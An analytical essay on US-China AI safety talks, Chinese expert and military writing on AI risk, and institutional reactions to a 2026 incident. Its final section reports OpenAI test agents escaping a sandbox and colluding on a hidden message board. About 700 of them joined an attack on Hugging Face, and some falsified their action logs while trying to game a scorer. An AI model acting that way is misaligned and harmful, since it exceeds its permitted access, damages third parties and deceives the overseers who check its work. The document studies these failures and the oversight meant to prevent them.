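According to CGAIG, the official dialogue goes back to a meeting between Xi and President Biden in San Francisco in November 2023. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant from the American side recalls that Beijing first gave the idea of a dialogue "a cold shoulder", partly because it resented export controls. Beijing changed its mind after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking carried little risk.

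Prospects for cooperation on AI between China and the United States were mixed in May 2026. When Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume talks, China's foreign ministry said the two countries needed to work together on developing and governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But CGAIG, the Fudan centre, pointed to a bill in Congress that would align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Concordia AI collected the views that Chinese experts published around the summit, including those of two scholars at Tsinghua and one at Fudan.

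Xiao Qian of Tsinghua made the most modest proposal. She called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow work on shared risks, such as exchanges on safety testing, exercises based on imagined accidents, common terminology and a way to communicate about incidents.

Xiao thinks the most pressing risks cross national borders, such as non-state actors gaining the means to carry out cyber or biological attacks. She also warned that one country might mistake a malfunction for an attack. If an AI agent run by a Chinese company accidentally damaged an American hospital network, American officials might be unable to tell from the damage whether it was deliberate, and during a crisis over Taiwan they might assume it was. A call from Beijing would help only if they believed it, and a real attacker would also claim it was an accident. Xiao's other proposals would help here,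 because officials who had seen the other side's tests and practised for accidents would not have to rely on a denial alone.

Sun Chenghao, also at CISS, wanted to build on the agreement between China and the United States in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. He proposed asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, taking it to the United Nations, and extending it to other strategic weapons, which experts could start defining in track 2 talks. He also wanted the two countries to examine nuclear systems and conflict scenarios step by step for risks. Sun considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would need to agree which uses were unacceptable.

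Another contributor to the CISS collection, Qi Haotian, explained why a general promise of human control is not enough. AI is embedded at many points in the systems that inform a commander's decision, not just at the launch button. A president could keep the promise by personally ordering a launch, but do so because an AI system had misread a satellite image. Sun's step-by-step review could catch that kind of problem, but it is the hardest of his proposals to carry out because each country would have to reveal something about its nuclear command. Sun acknowledged that neither is likely to be very open soon.

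Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan's CGAIG, set out three principles for cooperation:

- **Reciprocity.** Both countries should share information on incidents, model tests and detecting deepfakes. China would not accept risk assessments or reviews that the United States defined alone.
- **Bounded scope.** Talks should stick to serious dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. Governments should not use AI security as a reason to restrict open models, cloud services or scientific exchange.
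- **Openness.** Global governance should include developing countries and not become a club for a few technological powers.

The first principle would probably rule out basing a joint assessment on American tests of Chinese models, such as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. Cai aimed the second mostly at Washington, but it also applies to Beijing. By the end of October, Concordia AI was explaining new Chinese export controls on AI to its readers. The third principle conflicts a little with the May essay in which CICIR called for China and the United States to lead. Sun tried to satisfy both views by rejecting a "G2" while insisting that no framework could work without the two countries.

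None of these proposals required either government to slow down its AI companies. That made the proposals easier to accept, but it also meant they would do more to manage an accident than to prevent one.

### What the official talks have produced

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they started about four months after it. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the presidents met in Washington later that month, Bessent named out-of-control agents as one of the main risks on which the two sides hoped to reach a common understanding, the Chinese-language newspaper *Sing Tao Daily* reported.

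When the talks are held alongside trade negotiations, safety can become something to bargain with. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) presents four analysts' assessment of China's AI industry around the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The request that Alvin Graylin, one of the four, heard most often from Chinese contacts was for Washington to take companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Some of them also argued that American chip restrictions make Chinese AI less safe, because companies short of computing power use less of it for testing. They may be right, though they would want the chips whether or not it made AI safer.

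After the September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. The White House also said the two countries had agreed to use Trump's term. Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was still calling the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence, according to Xinhua.

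Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China would use the dialogue, to be held in Shenzhen, to share testing methods and create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not take major military action by itself and a human should always be involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the formal dialogue also took place that week.

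| Proposal | Who had made it | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Xiao, Cai | Agreed in September, but what would trigger its use was unclear |
| Exchanges on testing | Xiao, Cai, October 2025 dialogue | Planned, according to Bessent |
| Human control beyond nuclear weapons | Sun | Agreed for major military action, according to Bessent |
| Talks on loss of control | Sun, Cai, October 2025 dialogue | Bessent named out-of-control agents as a topic |
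| Wider international agreement | Sun, Cai | Trump opposed global AI rules in Shenzhen |

The match is close, except in the last row. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination on safety, but Trump objected to global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The scholars do not deserve all the credit for the hotline. Governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and Bessent pressed for this one. Chinese scholars with good connections may also have known what their government would accept and proposed that. Much is still missing from the military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work, and Qi's objection applies to it as much as to the nuclear promise.

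Track 2 experts could be more useful now in supplying the definitions. Graylin describes a proposal, from a session in Shanghai, based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for avoiding dangerous encounters without having to trust each other. China and the United States would agree on a list of AI incident types, a standard reporting form, and thresholds for deciding which incidents were urgent. CISS and Brookings could build on the years they have already spent on terminology.

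### Concordia AI and Zeng Yi's institute

Two Chinese organisations do much the same work as Western AI safety non-profits. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, is the closer match because it has no state parent and specialises in AI safety.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that, in its tests of frontier models, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

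Concordia AI also hosts safety forums at China's main AI conference. Its *Special Edition* (2025) describes the 2025 forum and Premier Li Qiang's opening of the conference that year. The speakers at the 2026 forum included Bengio, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, a group that few American non-profits could bring together in Shanghai.

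Concordia AI would probably lose this access if it campaigned against Chinese policy. It can question the details of a Chinese proposal, as it did with the conditions Zhang Linghan wanted to set for open-source developers, but a public campaign to stop Chinese companies from training larger models would be far riskier. American groups can be much more combative. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, has testified before Congress on AI and national security, and his group would not need an official's approval to campaign against a bill.

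Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is part of the state, since it opened under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but its research is among the boldest in China. In a publication by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo credits Zeng's group with steering Chinese research towards autonomous agents and catastrophic, even existential, risks. The group's tests are called ForesightSafety Bench.

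Triolo sees a division of labour in which Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the technical tools for testing and the groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for. He thinks China lacks a trusted independent evaluator like METR or Apollo Research, two Western non-profits that test advanced models. The Shanghai laboratory has the skills, but it also develops models and so would be judging its competitors. Zeng's institute has less of a commercial conflict, but the state that owns it also wants Chinese AI to succeed. Concordia AI is formally the most independent of the three, but it is a private group and, like METR and Apollo, cannot make a company hand over an unreleased model, so it depends on companies' goodwill.

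### Do Chinese experts worry about loss of control?

People who went to China in 2026 to discuss AI came away with different impressions. Graylin thought proposals about loss of control over AI were "unlikely to gain traction". His contacts close to the regulators understood safety mainly as security and control of information, and the AI companies treated it as following government rules. He expected more interest in stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

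Three Americans who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April were more hopeful. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that they had gone to make the American case on loss of control over AI and had found a basis for structured dialogue. They spoke at a Fudan forum and at the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing, and met researchers, officials and industry representatives in private. Steven Kelly presented a method for spotting early warnings of loss of control, based on how intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack.

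Triolo went to the same Shanghai conference as Graylin and saw a major change in Chinese thinking since 2025. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Kristy Loke, a third contributor to the collection, thought Xi's distinction between internal and external risks overlapped with Western worries about losing control of AI and misusing it.

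Much of this disagreement comes from who was talking to whom. Graylin's pessimism is about companies and regulators, while Triolo's optimism comes mainly from panels and meetings on AI safety, where people who worry about loss of control are easy to find. Even Graylin noticed that the subject was gaining attention in some safety institutions. The optimists are also a small circle, so their reports support one another less than independent accounts would. Triolo and Xiao were both delegates at the October 2025 dialogue, and Karson Elmgren, who made the April trip with Kelly and Beall, also co-wrote the study of how CnAISDA came about.

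Events since July have supported the optimists, at least on government policy. In September China's AI regulator flagged risks from loss of control, according to Concordia AI, and the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework described models that had evaded human control. Bessent then added runaway agents to the list of topics for the official talks. Graylin may still be right about the companies. Concordia AI found that safety against loss of control had stagnated, as one would expect if developers did only what regulators checked.

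The two sides may also disagree less about the danger than their choice of words suggests. Graylin found that Chinese AI companies define AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work", not as something conscious or godlike. An engineer who uses that definition may be unconcerned by a warning about superintelligence but still worry about an agent that ignores a shutdown command. Americans would probably get more useful answers by asking about that kind of agent.

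### Reading one statement with the MERICS questions

MERICS's report on Chinese think tanks suggests asking who a statement is for, what language it is in, and who published it when judging it. Xiao's essay in the CISS collection, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, is a good example to test with these questions.

Xiao wrote the essay for Americans, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing. She asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival but makes no similar request of Beijing. The essay is in English, so it was unlikely to start an argument among Chinese officials. Its publisher is a Tsinghua centre whose founding chair was a vice foreign minister. These facts suggest that the essay is meant to persuade, so readers have reason to be careful with its claims about China's own conduct.

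Xiao writes that China has repeatedly shown itself open to international dialogue on AI safety. That is fair for recent years, but it leaves out the earlier rebuffs that Biden administration officials remember. Her claim that experts on both sides share similar concerns is better supported, because American participants say the same.

CAICT's November 2025 report is better evidence than Xiao's essay of what Chinese officials were then likely to act on, because a ministry's own institute wrote it to help decide which risks to tackle first. It ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-low priority. Xiao has spent years in these meetings and may be sincere even when writing for foreigners, but the essay is more useful as a guide to the kinds of agreement that well-connected Chinese experts think Beijing could accept.

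The same questions apply to American texts. *Ahead of Beijing* appeared in English on 13 May, the day Trump's visit began, on the website of the Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly works. Its readers were people in Washington deciding whether talks with China were worthwhile. Kelly and colleagues had travelled to China to argue for cooperation on loss of control over AI. They reported that cooperation was possible, but named no Chinese participant who agreed with them.

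## What counts of texts and surveys of experts show, including military journals

A single essay shows that someone in China holds a view, but not how many others share it. To find that out, a researcher has to set a rule for choosing texts and read every text that fits it. Researchers have done something like this at least three times for Chinese writing on military AI, which is useful because China's military publishes little official guidance on the subject.

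### The military's research bodies

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has its own institutes. The Academy of Military Sciences is its top research body. After 2015 the PLA told the academy to combine new technology with new ways of fighting, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024). The National Defense University trains senior officers and publishes *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook of doctrine. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) explains that the textbook's 2020 edition made "intelligentized" war, fought with AI and autonomous systems, the main model of future conflict. The National University of Defense Technology does engineering research.

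Staff from all three write about AI in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper. The American military also has a National Defense University, but it buys much of its analysis from RAND.

### Falling behind the United States

For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), Jinghan Zeng collected every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in its Chinese title. The 140 articles date from 1988 to 2022 and total more than 800,000 characters. Zeng reviewed each one and used software to count the words.

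Ninety of the articles, or 64%, mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined. The writers treated it as both a rival and a model. Their interest in military AI rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the Pentagon announced a plan to keep its lead through new technology and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go. The most cited article in the sample is about AlphaGo's military uses. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, who co-wrote it, wrote elsewhere that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because it may not have time to do so during a war.

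Most authors wanted China to move urgently. Few urged caution, though Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. Zeng points out that people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. The search rule may add to this bias, since it would miss a paper on autonomous weapons and the laws of war unless the title contained both search terms. Frequent mentions of America could also reflect either fear or ordinary interest in a country that publishes a lot about its military plans.

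Many civilian scholars seem to have started worrying about falling behind in AI years after military authors did. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, write that Chinese scholars were more inclined to see China as America's equal in AI before 2022, but began to describe China as a "world leading follower" after ChatGPT. This is an informed impression, since they did not count texts.

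### Fifty-nine articles on obstacles

Bresnick, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched the same database for articles from 2020 to 2022 to learn what Chinese defence experts thought was holding their military back. After removing the irrelevant ones, Bresnick read the remaining 130 in full. Fifty-nine discussed obstacles to developing or using military AI.

Authors at the PLA or its academies wrote only 20 of the 59 articles. Defence companies and research organisations produced 16, civilian universities 12, and the other 11 had authors elsewhere or gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the military, the defence industry or other state bodies, but "Chinese military authors" describes the writers only loosely.

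Many of the scholars Bresnick cites did not trust AI. They worried that nobody could explain an AI system's decisions, that a system trained for one battlefield would fail on another, and that an enemy could fool it with specially designed inputs. Some feared that people could lose control of AI systems and that this could escalate a conflict. Most thought that new technologies could encourage arms races and pre-emptive strikes, but they still wanted China to build AI weapons.

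They also worried that China has little combat data for training AI, because it has not fought a war for more than four decades and its exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. Even data from a real battle might not help much, because it is hard to label correctly when the enemy is trying to deceive you.

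These are frank admissions for state-run journals. Bresnick argues that the writers had little reason to mislead anyone, since they were writing in Chinese for other Chinese specialists. I find this convincing for the paper records, but less so for general claims that China is behind, because some of the people making those claims wanted money. For example, the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones, and asked for an industrial policy to fund the companies that make them.

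The method may also make the authors sound more worried than they were. Criticising the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treated recommendations as evidence of weaknesses. An author who called for better communications counted as someone who thought the existing ones inadequate. That will often be right, but authors also make recommendations out of habit. Bresnick mostly uses words such as "some" and "many" to describe how common each fear was, so the total of 59 articles doesn't show how many expressed any particular fear. Zeng's sample comes from the same database and covers the same three years, so some articles may appear in both samples.

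### RAND's later sample

A RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), covered a more recent period, January 2024 to July 2025. It reviewed more than 100 pieces from 16 academic journals and from news media such as *PLA Daily*. Most of the research was about using AI to find and strike targets faster, and a smaller part was about logistics.

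PLA writers worried that the military lacked data, especially for fighting underwater and in the air, and that many officers did not understand AI well enough to use it. They expected enemies to hack AI systems or feed them fake signals. Some warned of "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the system has selected. Others feared that AI would make mistakes no human would make, and that officers might not notice them.

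Wang and colleagues found little about escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, political instability or AI acting outside human control. They called these possible blind spots but acknowledged that the PLA might discuss such subjects only in secret journals or leave them to civilians.

Wang and colleagues also found no articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", even though content security takes up much of the civilian regulators' time. They suggest that the PLA may assume any AI it uses will already be politically acceptable.

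### Whether the blind spot is real

Bresnick and the RAND team found similar practical worries but differed on the larger dangers.

| Subject | Bresnick, articles from 2020–2022 | Wang and colleagues, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable systems | Widespread concern | Several kinds of error discussed |
| Weak data | Discussed in detail | Discussed in detail |
| Escalation | A concern for most of the scholars cited | Little attention |
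| Loss of control | Raised by some authors | Little attention |

I think the difference more likely comes from the choice of journals, though Chinese authors may have lost interest in escalation after 2022 or become more careful about what they published. The RAND list consists mostly of engineering journals, such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*. An engineer explaining how drones can share targets has little reason to discuss nuclear war, whether in China or the United States. Bresnick searched a whole database, which brought in papers on strategic stability, ethics and law.

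The RAND team also had to rely on abstracts or summaries when a journal did not put its full text online, and these could easily leave out a warning about escalation that appears in a paper's last paragraphs. The team defended its sample partly by noting that the articles matched the PLA's stated goal of faster strikes. That is a reasonable check on what the PLA is working on, but it doesn't help show what its officers worry about.

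Escalation does come up elsewhere in Chinese military and strategic writing. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) cites articles on AI and nuclear stability from *PLA Daily*, a missile magazine and several policy journals. Chinese analysts fear that AI will help the United States find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea. If China then thought it could lose them in a first strike, it would be under pressure to act quickly in a crisis. AI could further shorten the time for a decision, and a system with poor data could misjudge the other side's actions. Neither side could predict how the other's AI would behave.

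Yuan chose examples rather than taking a systematic sample, so these articles show that such writing exists but not how common it is. Still, they make it hard to believe Chinese strategists have overlooked the subject.

There is also some evidence that civilians cover what the engineering journals leave out. The Jamestown Foundation reports that in April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng of CIIS, the foreign ministry's institute, published an article on how AI in nuclear command systems could cause escalation. The article appeared within the period the RAND team studied.

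The list of missing subjects also reflects RAND's own interests. Its centre for the geopolitics of AGI did the study, and two members of the team had recently written about the security problems that AGI might cause. A Chinese team that checked American missile journals for the same subjects would probably find gaps as well. The study still supports a narrower but useful conclusion, that technical journals for the people who design China's AI weapons seem to publish little about loss of control.

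### Comparison with the official line

In public, China presents itself as cautious about military AI. It was one of the first countries at the United Nations to call for the responsible use of AI weapons, according to Qiao-Franco and van Beek. Its ambassadors have accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority". China has also agreed with the United States that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

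Some military authors write in much the same way. In 2024, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology warned that AI weapons could start an arms race and make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad. The concern about control in Bresnick's articles also fits the official position. The diplomats do not mention the navy's paper records.

Government and military texts match less closely on weapons of mass destruction. In its arms control white paper of November 2025, the State Council warned about AI and dual-use chemicals. Wang and colleagues found little about this kind of danger in military publications from the preceding months. I would not take this as a disagreement between the government and the military, because a white paper on arms control has to deal with chemical weapons and an engineering journal does not.

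A larger difference with the West may lie in what "control" means. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) mapped the Chinese debate using official, military and academic sources, and identified party-led human control and deliberate ambiguity as two of its main principles. A Western reader may take human control to mean that an officer can stop a drone, but a Chinese author may also mean that the officer obeys the party, which would not make the drone any safer. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) also found many grey areas in China's position, even though China has repeatedly supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

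The PLA keeps buying AI, whatever fears appear in military journals. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) searched thousands of the PLA's published requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 for AI used in areas such as command, surveillance and targeting. These requests are better evidence of what the military wants than journal articles are, because the military intends to pay for the results. They don't show what the military fears, and they would leave out secret purchases.

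Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that *PLA Daily* in 2026 cited the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as a reason to adopt AI faster. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, considers it impossible to measure accurately how much AI Chinese forces now use.

### What a survey would add

All of these researchers read what people had chosen to publish. A scientist who thinks loss of control is nonsense will probably never write an article about it, and neither will one who worries about it but has other work to do. A survey of a random sample can reach both.

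Profiles of well-known scientists are a poor substitute for surveys of experts. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three of them. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory wants safety to improve as fast as capability. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

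Most of the statements in these profiles come from Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to impress foreigners. But the profiles cover these three people because they are among the most outspoken on safety, and Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. The profiles show that some very senior people take the danger seriously, but not how many other researchers agree with them.

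Comparing a Chinese survey with a Western one would also require careful wording. Words such as *anquan* and "AGI" are too ambiguous to use without explanation. Two researchers with the same opinion could easily give different answers to "Is AGI a threat to humanity?" It would be better to describe a system, such as one that can do most office jobs and sometimes ignores an instruction to stop, and ask how likely it is to cause a disaster.

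Respondents would also have to trust the pollster. A Chinese scientist may hesitate to call a national priority dangerous, and an American scientist with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to play down the danger.

Zeng, Bresnick and the RAND team sampled only Chinese texts, so their results can't show whether Chinese institutes write about catastrophe, content security, jobs or falling behind more often than Western ones do. That would require applying the same definitions to matching publications from both, such as several years of annual reports from comparable institutes. CAICT's comparison of Chinese and foreign safety tests is informative but doesn't answer the question, because an institute can test for one danger and write mostly about another.

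### What reaches English readers

Most English-language readers see only what somebody chose to translate or summarise, not the samples or the originals. The people who do this work usually want to learn about either AI safety or the Chinese threat.

Suppose that out of 1,000 Chinese articles on AI, 20 discuss loss of control and 200 discuss defeating the American military. A safety newsletter summarises 12 of the 20, and a defence analyst translates 12 of the 200. Both are accurate, but someone who read only one of them would think that Chinese experts wrote about little except loss of control, or little except war with the United States.

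In 2024 CSIS published *Chinese Assessments of AI*, in which two experts, Arcesati and Creemers, assessed Chinese thinking on AI risk. The newly translated material consisted of a CAICT white paper, a vice minister's remarks, a report of a State Council meeting and an essay by a professor and a master's student. Both experts read these sensibly, and Creemers concluded that together they sketched the parameters of China's approach to advanced technology. Four texts can illustrate that conclusion, but the evidence for it has to come from the experts' wider knowledge of China.

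An important text can also take a long time to reach a wider audience. In January 2025, *PLA Daily* ran a full-page essay on AGI and war. That same month, *PLA Watch #1* (2025), a Center for China Analysis newsletter on Chinese military writing, covered the PLA's views on AGI. Yet in 2026, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong posted a translation of the essay, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026), and still called China's military discourse an underused source on its AGI ambitions.

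The most important documents may never be published. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, from the German policy institute SWP, notes that many key military documents are classified. It treats published Chinese analyses mainly as communication with the party leadership or on its behalf. That seems right for a commentary in *PLA Daily*, but too strong for a technical article about missing data. Chinese analysts who study the American military face secrecy too, but they can read congressional testimony and open criticism of the Pentagon.

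The RAND team thought the PLA might keep its discussion of escalation in restricted journals. If it does, the officers who worry most about escalation may be the ones foreigners are least likely to read. The restricted papers could equally be more aggressive than the published ones, and reading more public articles would not settle which is true.

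## How Chinese and Western institutes responded to the same AI incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had lowered their safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

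Institutes in both countries soon had to explain the same event, so their reactions are easier to compare than their general writing on AI.

### What METR found

The most detailed account comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had set up an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to fool the scoring program.

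The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the records the team examined contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, though its investigators said the agents were often unreliable. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. They also said they worried that their report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in. The Chinese commentators had no such access and worked mostly from what American companies had disclosed.

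### Chinese reactions from July to October

*Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, posted a commentary by Zhong Yan on its website on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement. Zhong compared the agents to exam candidates who climb out of the room and search the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong argued that they had pursued a single goal too hard, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that covers the planet in paper clips, and sensibly concluded that an AI can pass every check on what it says and still do something dangerous through hundreds of small actions. Zhong also included the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

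Zhong then argued that the European Union regulated AI too strictly, while the United States let the market lead and paid too little attention to safety, and that the incident was an example of the result. This is partly fair, since no American federal law required OpenAI to report what had happened. But China's rules mostly exempt research, so a Chinese laboratory could probably have run a similar internal test without asking a regulator.

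By mid-August Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases of their own, and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Guangming Daily asked two Chinese experts about these cases on 14 August. Shao Pengming, who runs an institute on technology strategy and security at Shenzhen Technology University, thought the failure of safeguards to keep up with what agents could do mattered more than whether AI had suddenly gone out of control.

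Shao shared the familiar worry that a country could mistake an AI accident for an attack, and added that existing legal rules do not settle whether the developer, the tester or the user is responsible for such an accident.

The other expert, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, told the newspaper that failing to develop AI would be the greatest danger, but that a serious accident could destroy public trust and hold development back. She was more specific in a 31 August article for Americans in Foreign Policy, where she proposed that the two governments name emergency contacts for AI incidents and set up a joint technical working group. She also wrote that Beijing had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the coming talks, and so had let Washington shape them. The criticism is mild, but her May essay had asked nothing of Beijing, and this time her centre also published the passage in Chinese.

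China Central Television covered the incident again in late September, after a United Nations scientific panel published a briefing on it. Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at CISS, said experts, who once had only scenarios, now had real cases to investigate. He wanted governments to match the depth of testing to what a system can do, give outside evaluators confidential access, require reports of serious accidents and near misses, and make companies prove they can interrupt an agent.

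Zeng Yi, whom the programme introduced as a professor at Renmin University, thought the agents had learned unethical methods from the internet and that nobody had trained them firmly enough to avoid using them. Zeng blamed both the companies and the regulators in the countries where the incidents occurred, and called for checks by neutral bodies that sit between companies and governments. Zeng also runs a safety institute that could do such work, and so has an interest in the proposal. But METR's staff want something similar. According to The Decoder, they think independent investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records and interview a company's employees.

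Hu Naying, a deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, gave the most technical Chinese response on 28 October in a newspaper published by Xinhua. Hu wrote that the cases did not prove that AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious. Some of the tests were run without protections that ordinary users would have, and looking up a public answer is much less harmful than breaking into a working system.

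However, CAICT had tried to reproduce the behaviour, and under certain test conditions some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu did not name the models or say how many tests were run, so outsiders cannot tell whether the behaviour was common or whether Chinese models were involved.

Hu gave three causes. Developers reward a model for finishing a task with too little regard for how it does so. They also rely on weak barriers, such as a written instruction not to use the internet, when they should cut the connection. A single test of a model's final answers can also miss bad behaviour hidden among thousands of normal actions. Hu's remedies included independent testing before the release of highly autonomous models, new tests after major updates, and clear responsibility for risky experiments. Hu acknowledged that China's methods for testing models during development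 still needed work, and did not blame the United States.

### American reactions

In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien of IAPS, the American institute that had surveyed possible Chinese counterparts, called the incident a "clear warning shot". They considered it the first confirmed case of AI models carrying out an entire attack on an uninvolved organisation by themselves. They found that even the new state AI laws in California, Illinois and New York would probably not have forced OpenAI to report it. They wanted rules for reporting incidents with internal models, permanent identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, and better AI tools for defenders.

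The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) focused on diplomacy. It recommended that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the incident, then ask whether China would discuss slowing development of the most advanced AI. It also proposed an "AI red phone", an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a regular working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. It called the Trump administration's idea of letting AI companies police themselves insufficient.

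Carnegie's paper is harder to classify as a response to the incident. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) was published on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, but does not mention Hugging Face. Sheehan argued for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer out of self-interest and exchanges some testing methods with the other. His colleague Singer had already urged in May that the two governments start talking, so Carnegie's researchers did not need the incident to reach this view.

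The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington institute that favours faster adoption of technology, took the most relaxed position. In September its president, Daniel Castro, opposed a bill to ban superintelligence, saying that many of the worst risks "remain speculative" (ITIF, 2026). He complained in an essay, *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?*, that politicians spent too much time on guardrails, and he listed AI that might "go rogue" among the subjects of "dire headlines". Neither text mentions the incident. Castro did support testing and monitoring, and in October ITIF argued that competition law should let companies develop safety standards together.

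| Writer or institute | Diagnosis | Blame | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong Yan, *Qiushi* website | Agents pursued one goal too hard | American market-first policy | Laws, monitoring, limits on agents |
| Shao Pengming | Autonomy has outgrown safeguards | Outdated governance | Stronger governance, few details |
| Xiao Qian | AI failures can cross borders | Mistrust on both sides | Emergency contacts, joint working group |
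| Sun Chenghao | Hypothetical risks have become real | Nobody named | Outside checks, incident reports |
| Zeng Yi | Agents learned unethical methods | Companies and their regulators | Neutral third-party checks |
| Hu Naying, CAICT | Ability has outpaced constraints | Poor training, isolation and monitoring | Tests before release and after updates |
| METR | Agents cooperated to fool a scorer | Not part of its investigation | Independent investigations |
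| IAPS | Developers struggle to contain capable models | OpenAI's controls, gaps in reporting law | Reporting rules, agent identifiers |
| Center for American Progress | Control needs more time to catch up | Competition, reliance on self-policing | Talks on slowing development |
| Carnegie (Sheehan) | Nobody yet knows how to keep advanced AI safe | The race between two powers | Safety work in parallel |
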